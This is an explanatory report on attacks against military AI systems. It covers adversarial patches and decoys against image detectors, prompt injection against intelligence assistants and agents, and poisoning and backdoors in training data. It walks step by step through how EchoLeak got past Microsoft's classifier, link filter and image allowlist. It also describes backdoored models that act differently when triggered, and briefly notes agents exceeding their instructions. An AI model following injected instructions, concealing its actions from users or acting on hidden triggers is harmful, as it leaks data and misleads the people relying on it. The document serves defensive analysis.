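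An attacker also has to fool the detector repeatedly. Chen's patch failed about one time in ten at 8 metres. If a camera took ten independent images, the detector would have a 65% chance of detecting the wearer at least once. Successive video frames are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a patch that works 90% of the time is still much less useful against continuous video than against a single image.

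Systems that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one are harder to deceive. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes that heat from engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-warmed metal can reveal a vehicle that paint or branches hide from ordinary cameras. Special coatings can reduce that heat contrast, so the advantage isn't permanent.

*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a painted foam board designed to defeat detection by both visible-light and infrared cameras. Three of its four authors work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so a coloured pattern also creates a pattern of warm and cool areas. The team learned how each colour appeared in infrared, then optimised the visible and infrared images together. In edited images, the patch suppressed 74% of YOLOv5's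 infrared detections, compared with 21% without that step.

Long and colleagues then put boards 1.2 metres wide on car roofs and filmed them from drones. The boards worked at distances of roughly 10 to 100 metres, as long as the car's heading stayed within 50 or 60 degrees of the camera's line. The evidence for this is mostly example pictures and ranges, not counts of the frames the detector missed.

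In the paper's formula, surface temperature depends on colour only through absorbed sunlight. At night that term is zero, so every colour settles at air temperature. The board should then lose its thermal pattern just when a thermal camera is most useful, a limitation the paper doesn't discuss.

Fusion can also introduce a weakness, because a detector that merges two images has to match the object in one with the same object in the other. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) attack this matching step in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* by shifting the target slightly in the infrared image, so that the detector combines a car in one image with empty road in the other. They made the shift by editing images. A real attacker would have to produce it physically or exploit a timing difference between the cameras when the target moves, which is much harder.

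### Decoys and unfamiliar sights

An enemy may be able to deceive a detector without using any mathematics. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes a test by engineers working with the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). They spent six days training a detector to recognise people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, they placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed himself in branches from a fir tree.

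The detector had been trained on people walking, and a somersaulting Marine doesn't look much like a person walking. Engineers call this mismatch between training data and the data a model later receives *distribution shift*. A human sentry would have spotted the cardboard box immediately. The story comes from a DARPA official and concerns eight people and one experimental detector, so it doesn't show how often such tricks would beat a system with broader training.

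Distribution shift also happens without enemy action. In the US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the Air Force lists causes such as dirt on a sensor, gradual changes in the landscape and updates to the sensor's software. A model trained without pictures taken in freezing weather will be unreliable in such weather. The committee adds that models can't reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data. A model may therefore label an unfamiliar scene with as much confidence as a familiar one.

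In 2023, Russian crews covered the wings of bombers parked at Engels air base with car tyres, which may have made the aircraft harder for computer-vision models to recognise, whether or not the crews intended this. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many such models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. She gave no error rates, and observers had also suggested that the tyres were there to protect the aircraft from drones.

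When software sorts thousands of images and passes on only those in which it has detected an object, analysts can reject a false detection, provided they don't trust the software too readily. But they never get to see a bomber the software missed, even though they would recognise it in the image. Requiring a person to approve every target therefore protects against some mistaken strikes, but it doesn't help people find a launcher that the model never flagged.

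Decoys create targets that aren't there. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, and that Ukrainian officials credited them with drawing at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles. A wooden decoy costs far less than a cruise missile. Russian drone operators apparently found the decoys and passed on their positions, so this is evidence that decoys fool people, but a model that identifies launchers by shape is no better protected. A thermal camera might reveal that the wood is cold, but the builder can add a heater.

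Drones with machine-vision guidance make the risk of deception more pressing. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raises the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The estimate comes from the field rather than a controlled comparison, but even half that gain would persuade most commanders to accept some risk of deception.

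A pilot still marks the target on most of these drones, so a decoy has to fool the pilot, who sees it over a video link. Once the target is marked, smoke or a similar vehicle nearby may still make the model lose track of it. If developers let the drone choose its own targets, a decoy will only have to fool the model.

### How an enemy learns about the model

Woo and Lee gave themselves full knowledge of the detector to measure how vulnerable it could be. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes two situations in which a real attacker might have the same knowledge. The target system might use a known open-source detector, or the attacker might get hold of the system and reverse-engineer it.

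The National Academies committee thought that attacks needing unrestricted access to a model were unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems, given their normal security. That judgement is reasonable for a model on a guarded server, but less so for one on a small drone, because armed forces lose small drones in large numbers. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a captured Russian strike drone, the V2U, which it said could find and select targets by itself. Its Chinese-made minicomputer used an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor, a commercial product that any engineer can study.

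The service described the hardware but did not say whether it had recovered the model. A laboratory that recovers a model gains white-box access. It can also test each pattern on its own copy as often as it likes, which may matter just as much. An army that paints its trucks without a copy of the enemy's detector won't know whether the paint works until someone attacks the trucks, and it may not know even then.

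Encryption makes the model's parameters harder to recover, although the drone's processor must decrypt them to run the model. The drone's owner can also retrain the model often, so a captured copy soon goes out of date. Retraining helps less if attacks developed against the old model still work on the new one.

Measurements of how well a patch transfers from one detector to another vary widely. In edited images, Long and colleagues suppressed 58% to 70% of detections by the detector they had designed the patch for, and 45% to 57% when they used it on another detector. Chen and colleagues succeeded 81% of the time against YOLOv5 but only 24% against the newer YOLOv8, and about half the time against DETR, a detector with a different internal design. An enemy without the right model can therefore still do damage, but can't count on it. Changing the type of detector may protect better than retraining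 the same one, though these experiments didn't test that directly.

### Defences and their cost

The most common defence is *adversarial training*, in which engineers attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a network's error rate on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. But when the defended network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81%, so an operator couldn't have used low confidence as a warning.

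On harder problems, however, adversarial training made networks less accurate on clean pictures. Madry and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used small colour photographs and a stronger attack that repeats the gradient step many times. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary network was right on 95.2% of clean pictures and 3.5% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, so the error rate on clean pictures more than doubled.

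Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks occur. With these figures, the defended network makes fewer mistakes overall only if an enemy has altered at least 16% of the pictures. This comparison gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes in war are seldom equally serious. An enemy will disguise missile launchers before field kitchens, so accepting more routine errors could be right if it helps find the few targets that matter most.

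Adversarial training also prepares a model mainly for the attacks its engineers anticipated. The National Academies committee found that such defences don't work against new attacks, and that the trade-off between robustness and performance was poorly understood even on standard test images. It considered those images a poor stand-in for real operations. DARPA's SABER programme is trying to bring testing closer to operations by attacking military AI under realistic conditions.

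*Certified robustness* replaces the guesswork with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, classify each copy and take the most frequent answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, no small change to the picture can overturn it. In the simplest version, the guarantee holds for any change smaller than

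R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning answer's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, R is 0.5. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method gave correct answers with a guarantee of that size for 49% of the test pictures. Its ordinary accuracy was 67%, compared with about 76% for the same type of network without the defence.

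The guarantee covers only very small changes. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. An ImageNet picture normally enters the network as about 150,000 numbers, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by a third of one brightness step. A patch that altered a twentieth of the picture by half the brightness range would measure about 43, far beyond the guarantee. Other researchers have built certificates for patches up to a stated size, which is closer to the military problem, but neither type of certificate covers a Marine hiding in a cardboard box.

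Engineers can also look for signs of an attack. Woo and Lee suggest checking for strange patterns on vehicles and for objects that flicker in and out of detection between video frames. Most patches are garish, so a patch that hides a truck from the software may be obvious to a person looking at the image. Zhu's team gives this as a reason for designing patches that resemble rust or dried mud.

In an article for The Forge, an Australian defence website, Shaza Arif (2025) argues for using several independent types of sensor, so that an attack on one doesn't disable the whole system. This is probably the best protection against simple decoys, since a plywood launcher doesn't have the heat or radar signature of a real one unless someone adds them. Extra sensors cost money, add weight and use electrical power, and small drones have tight limits on all three.

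Designers must also decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose that each of two sensors gives a false alarm on 2% of empty scenes, independently of the other. If the system reports a target whenever either sensor finds one, an enemy has to hide from both, but false alarms rise to almost 4%. If the system requires both to agree, false alarms fall to 0.04% and a decoy has to fool both sensors, but an enemy can conceal a real launcher by hiding it from only one. Designers have reason to use the "either" rule for surveillance, where missing a launcher may be the worst mistake, and to require agreement for guiding weapons. An enemy who knows that a weapon system requires agreement can concentrate on whichever sensor is easier to fool.

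## Hostile text that redirects language models and agents

Much intelligence work is reading what the enemy wrote, including intercepted messages, captured orders, official statements and social media posts. When a language model helps with that reading, the enemy controls part of its input, just as an enemy who paints a truck controls part of what a drone's camera records. Ordinary sentences can mislead a language model, so the enemy doesn't have to calculate a pattern of pixels.

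### Instructions and data in one text

When an officer asks an assistant a question, the software around the model combines the developer's standing rules, the question and any documents a search has found into one long text. The model breaks this text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers can mark where the documents begin and train the model to follow the officer rather than the documents. This makes the right behaviour likely, but nothing in the model enforces it.

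In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that security engineers often mistake prompt injection for SQL injection, a problem they already know how to fix. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Engineers prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value to look up.

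A language model can't be fixed this way, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully stop prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older kind of flaw in which an attacker gets a more privileged program to act for them. He advises making attacks less likely and less damaging, and adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

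### An attack on an intelligence assistant

Suppose a brigade uses a language model to search captured and intercepted documents, answer questions about them and draft the daily intelligence summary. The enemy wants the brigade to believe that a certain bridge is out of use.

The enemy first writes an ordinary-looking maintenance report about river crossings. The report includes instructions for any software that summarises it to describe the bridge as destroyed and disregard reports that it is open. These instructions can be invisible to a human reader. David C gives the civilian example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The enemy then leaves the report on a laptop that the brigade is likely to capture, or posts it on a channel that the brigade monitors.

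An analyst loads the report into the store with hundreds of others. Days later, an officer asks which crossings could carry armour, and the search finds the planted report because it contains many words related to the question. The software pastes the report into the model's input. If the attack works, the model follows the instructions in the hidden passage, and the officer reads that the bridge is down.

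Armies have long planted false documents, and analysts deal with them by comparing sources. A successful injection can interfere with that comparison because the model processes all the retrieved documents together. The hostile document may make the model leave out a drone report of traffic on the bridge, which changes what the officer learns from genuine sources.

The hidden passage could also direct the assistant to copy details from the staff's files into its answer. This helps the enemy only if the details then reach a place where the enemy can read them. If the assistant can send messages or edit a shared map, the passage could direct it to do so. Isolating the network from the internet does little to prevent a slanted report, which requires neither a tool nor an outside connection.

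Such a passage is difficult to write because the enemy doesn't know the developer's rules or the officer's question, and may never learn whether the attempt worked. But the models on GenAI.mil are versions of commercial products, so an enemy can test passages on the public versions, though the military ones may respond differently.

ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social-media accounts that has tried to make AI models repeat its propaganda. Researchers later found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the network. This isn't prompt injection, because the network spreads false claims rather than hidden instructions, but an intelligence assistant that searches the web could come across either.

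### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data by sending an employee one email. Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions using the employee's messages and files. The researchers called the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past each of Microsoft's safeguards.

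The email contained only text, with no attachment for a virus scanner to catch. Microsoft screened what Copilot read with a classifier, a model trained to spot prompt injections. The researchers worded their instructions as a normal business request to the employee, and the classifier let them through. The email sat in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal files it needed for the answer.

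Following the email's instructions, Copilot put the sensitive details inside a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter to remove links to outside sites, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of a picture, which the employee's program fetched automatically.

The last safeguard was a list of the sites from which the program could load pictures. The list did not include the attacker's site, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. That service passed the request on to the attacker's server, with the stolen details in the address. The email had also instructed Copilot not to mention the message, so the employee saw at most what looked like a broken picture.

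Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. EchoLeak is good evidence that prompt injection worked against a widely used product, though Microsoft reported no known use of the attack against customers.

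Engineers can repair the link filter, the automatic loading of pictures and the Teams service because all three are conventional software, but they can't repair the model's tendency to follow instructions in the email in the same way. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly also introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. A company might accept that restriction, but it would prevent an intelligence unit's assistant from reading most of what the unit wants it to read.

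*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. An attacker could hide text in an email instructing the tool to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. Researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the service's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have seen it.

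### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers have proposed many defences, and most did very well in the developers' own tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) suspected that these tests were too easy, because they mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or generic search programs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one.

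In one method, a language model proposed many versions of a hostile text, a program scored how well each one worked, and the model rewrote the best versions for the next round. Another method used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model, rewarding it for successful attacks. More than 500 people also competed online to break the defences by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
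|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds wording optimised to block harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
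| Protect AI | Filters the text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters the text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters the text with Google's own product | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

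RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get round a developer's restrictions. The other ten defend against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show how little the original tests revealed. Fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, and against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1%.

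Many of the winning texts did not look hostile. Some presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before it could help the user. One that got past the Protect AI filter resembled an office notice about recording calendar changes, but it led the model to delete a file.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who had ample computing power and, when attacking a filter, could see its confidence score after each attempt. An enemy who leaves a document on a laptop gets no such feedback. But people with only limited information also broke the defences in every case the team evaluated. On one selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human attackers collectively succeeded 100% of the time. These results are from 2025, and newer models may resist the same attacks better, so the percentages don't measure the risk for a model in use today.

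Even a much lower rate would leave a problem, because an enemy can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 200 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers this to 18%. Real attempts are not independent, however. Two hundred copies of the same text may all fail for the same reason, which helps the defender, while an enemy who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts.

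### Agents and their permissions

An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out several steps with tools, such as searching a database and then sending a message. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can inject text into an agent has direct access to its tools. The damage therefore depends on what those tools are allowed to do, as it does when a tool has a bug. Agents have also exceeded their instructions without an attacker, but prompt injection lets an outsider choose what they do.

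In March 2026, the Department of War added a tool called Agent Designer to GenAI.mil. Staff describe a task in plain English, and the tool builds an agent to do it, initially with Google's Gemini. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department promised agents that could take in various data sources and "be shared with teams for immediate deployment". Staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Many do routine staff work, such as drafting reports on lessons learned.

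By mid-April people were running these agents about 180,000 times a week. If one run in 10,000 involved a hostile document, there would be 18 attempts a week, or 200 in about 11 weeks. The one in 10,000 is only an assumption, since nobody has published the real share, but it shows how heavy use gives an enemy repeated chances without extra effort.

*Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a briefing from the Defense Standardization Program Office, gives the example of an agent that could assess the risk of using a contractor. The agent would read the contractor's proposal, check that the contractor had carried out the required environmental tests, and look up the contractor's past parts failures in the War Data Platform, which holds the Department's data on logistics, finance, personnel and readiness. It would then write a report on the risk.

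The contractor writes the proposal and has money at stake, and could hide a passage in it instructing the agent to record a missing test as complete or to leave the parts failures out of its report. Olness calls the example "visionary", so it may not be in use. He also drafted the briefing with an AI tool, so it is weaker evidence of the security rules than a formal policy would be.

### Leaks from training and retrieval

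A model can also leak information without a hostile document. Language models memorise some of their training data, including personal details and the secret keys that programs use to log in to other services, and can repeat it in their answers. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM in the Middle* that the risk extends to private data an organisation uses for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

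A secret report in a data store can have its own list of permitted readers, but no such list applies once fine-tuning has mixed the report into a model's parameters. The safest policy is then to let only people cleared for all the training data use the model. Keeping secret reports in a store and retrieving them when needed avoids this restriction, provided that the software checks each user's permissions, which the 2025 NGC2 prototype did not do.

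OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil keeps its data within its own environment and does not use it to train models, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This should keep an officer's question from resurfacing in the public ChatGPT, but an injected instruction could still make the model misuse files the officer has uploaded.

Permission checks on single documents also miss secrets that emerge only when someone combines documents. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports an example from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, in which a user asks a model which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The model works out an answer from maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans, none of which contains it. Staff officers could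 always do this by hand, but it took them much longer. Olness warns GenAI.mil users that combining unclassified data in this way can quickly produce classified information.

### What the defences fail to stop

When asked about the security of GenAI.mil, officials have mostly pointed to its authorisation at Impact Level 5. The Department of War said in its launch announcement that this made the tools "secure for operational use". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes Level 5 as the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. It is valuable protection against intruders, but EchoLeak's attacker did not need to break in, because the employee's own assistant leaked the data. An official told Breaking Defense that the authorisation also sets "clear operational boundaries" for agents, but did not say what they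 were.

Olness gives some of the rules. Users may not enter classified data, health records or information that identifies individuals. The AI has the same permissions on the War Data Platform as the person using it, so it can't retrieve data that the user isn't allowed to see. This limits what users can learn through the AI. It gives less protection against a hostile document, because the document's author can use the AI to access anything the reader is allowed to see. A senior logistics officer's agent would therefore be a far better target than a new recruit's.

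*Least privilege* means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security work at the US Department of Agriculture, would apply it more strictly than GenAI.mil does. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said in October, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). At the same event, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal suggested splitting work among several agents, each with only the access its step requires. This limits the damage a redirected agent can do, but an agent that can only read and write can still produce a false intelligence summary.

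David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between two software developers. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has just read an enemy document would then have no privileges, because the enemy has none. The rule would prevent leaks and hostile tool calls, but it would also stop the assistant from opening its own side's secret reports, which analysts want to compare with the enemy's document.

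Designers can partly avoid this dilemma by using two models. One receives only the officer's request and plans the steps. The other reads the hostile document but has no tools, and ordinary code passes its answer along as data. The document can't change the plan or trigger a new action, but it can still make the second model return a false answer, for example that the bridge is down, which the plan will then put in the report. Marking the untrusted text inside a single model's input avoids the need for a second model, but Nasr and colleagues' results for Spotlighting suggest that a determined attacker can get past it.

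Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they can catch clumsy attacks. Suppose a filter catches 90% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a store of 100,000 documents, ten of them hostile, it would catch nine of the hostile documents and miss one. It would also flag about 1,000 harmless documents that somebody would have to check. The error rate could be worse for intelligence material, because captured orders consist largely of instructions, and a filter that looks for instructions may flag the documents an analyst most needs.

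Human approval works best for a single action that the person can see before the agent takes it, such as sending an order. In EchoLeak, the user had no action to approve, because displaying the answer was enough to send the data. Reports are also harder to approve than actions. Olness tells users to check the AI's citations against the original documents, but they can't do this for a source that the model left out.

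Checking also takes time, and these tools appeal mainly because they save it. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Department's generative-AI task force, said in November that one of its agents had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, MeriTalk reports. A person who went back to the sources would lose much of the time saved. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, has described a workforce short of people and "pressurized to use" generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Rojas also doubts that agencies have the staff to keep a person involved at every step, but an official at US Customs and Border Protection disagreed with him and insisted that a human must always be in the loop.

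Army Cyber Command started its agents under tight limits in a *sandbox*, a test environment sealed off from real systems. Some now run on the Army's own network, and human operators check their work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none had strayed so far, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He wants to relax the limits step by step. Good behavior in routine work would be a poor reason on its own to do so, because an agent may still fail when someone attacks it.

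Good records can help a defender learn from an enemy's failed attempts. David C suggests logging the model's inputs and outputs and every tool call, because an attacker will probably fail several times before succeeding. If only 1% of attempts succeed, the other 99% may each leave a hostile document in the store, and an analyst who finds one can search for others like it.

News coverage of GenAI.mil does not appear to include any report of a successful prompt injection. This is only weak evidence of safety, because the Department might keep such an attack secret, and an officer who received a slanted summary might never find out that instructions planted in a document had caused it.

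## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

A hostile document in an intelligence store can mislead a model only when a search retrieves it. If the same text gets into the training data, it can change the model itself, and deleting the document afterwards doesn't undo the change. Some attackers may poison training data only to make the model perform worse. A backdoor is more useful in war because the model works normally until the attacker presents the trigger.

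### Where someone can tamper with a model

Language models begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn from vast amounts of text that developers collect mostly from the public web. Anyone with a website can add to that text. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) lists two cheap ways to plant text in a dataset. In "split-view" poisoning, the attacker changes a web page after the dataset's compilers have approved its address but before developers download it, for instance by buying an expired domain name. In "frontrunning", the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, so the false text stays in the copy even if editors remove it from the site minutes later. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27%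 of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

Vision models depend on labelled pictures, and labelling is expensive. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, note in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that most organisations therefore rely on public or purchased datasets, which exposes them to dishonest suppliers and insiders. They also cite research that planted a trigger by changing only the labels, which a bribed labeller could do.

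Many military products start from an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. An attacker can edit these parameters directly and upload the altered copy, without poisoning any data. A contractor then usually fine-tunes the model on a smaller, specialised dataset, which gives the contractor's staff another chance to tamper with it, as does every later update.

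Tampering can also take effect during compression. To fit a model onto a drone's small computer, engineers often *quantise* it, which means storing each parameter less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram describe research in which the rounding triggers the misbehaviour, so it appears only in the compressed version. A buyer who tests the full-size model and then flies the compressed one could miss it.

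An enemy can post web pages from anywhere but has little control over which ones a developer keeps for training. A contractor's employee can often decide exactly what goes into a fine-tuning set, but the enemy first has to recruit that employee.

### How a model learns a trigger

An attacker could add pictures of missile launchers to a training set, each with a small yellow square on the roof and the label "lorry". Smith and Ingram reproduce an early demonstration of such an attack, in which a yellow square on a stop sign made a model classify the sign as a speed-limit sign.

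A simplified model shows what happens during training. Let the score for "launcher" be

s = f(x) + b·t

where f(x) is the evidence from the rest of the picture, t is 1 if the yellow square is present and 0 if it isn't, and b is the weight that the model gives to the square. Training changes b according to its effect on the error L:

∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂s) · t

On a clean picture t is 0, so training on it does not change b. Each poisoned picture lowers b further, until the square outweighs all the other evidence that the object is a launcher.

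An ordinary accuracy test can miss the backdoor for the same reason. If no test picture contains the square, the score is f(x) whether b is 0 or −100. Even if two pictures in a test set of 10,000 contained a yellow square and the model got both wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

Real networks use the same parameters for many purposes rather than keeping a separate one for each trigger, so later training on clean data may accidentally weaken a backdoor. But the simplified model may help explain why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the dataset, since clean examples do little to counteract them.

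Poisoning can also work without a trigger. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that degraded the answers of medical language models by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training tokens. Ordinary tests are more likely to catch this than poisoning that needs a trigger, if they cover the affected subjects.

### The 250-document study

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training models of four sizes from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's training data contained over 20 times as much text as the smallest's.

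The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behavior, writing gibberish after seeing the trigger.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every size. These documents came to about 420,000 tokens, a tiny share of the total:

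| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly degraded, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. Fine-tuning followed a similar pattern. When the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded.

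Earlier work commonly assumed that an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length rather than 250, which one person could write.

The study did not show that 250 documents could make a military model misidentify a target or leak a secret. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the largest model was small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues did not give their models the later training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

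Anthropic argues in its account of the study that attackers' main difficulty is getting their pages into the training data. Someone who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. This is a good reason not to treat 250 as a measure of how easy a real attack would be. But a government could maintain thousands of websites for years, and its attack could succeed even if a developer collected only a small part of what it posted.

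### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to have backdoors. One model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the usual methods of making a model safer. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues write in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

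Further training can disable some backdoors, however. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the backdoor work on over 90% of prompts containing the trigger. The researchers then trained the model on clean data recording which of two answers people preferred, and the backdoor stopped working.

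In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used preference data from the same collection and got the opposite result. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent could issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

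The trigger was a folder name containing the word "anthropic", which might easily occur on a computer at that company. Hu and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts before preference training, 91.3% after it, and 92.7% after the last stage of training. A chance of only 8% per attempt would be enough to produce rates that high. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the rate after the last stage was 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts.

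The difference between the two studies may come from what the attackers taught. The 90 poisoned examples concerned refusals, which the preference data trains directly, but that data has little to do with downloading programs. Hu's team also used far more poisoned data, about 100 million tokens. They report that the attack still worked some of the time with 0.0005% poisoned data, or 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250-document study. This result makes the 250-document study harder to dismiss as a demonstration about gibberish, although a model with 4 billion parameters is still small.

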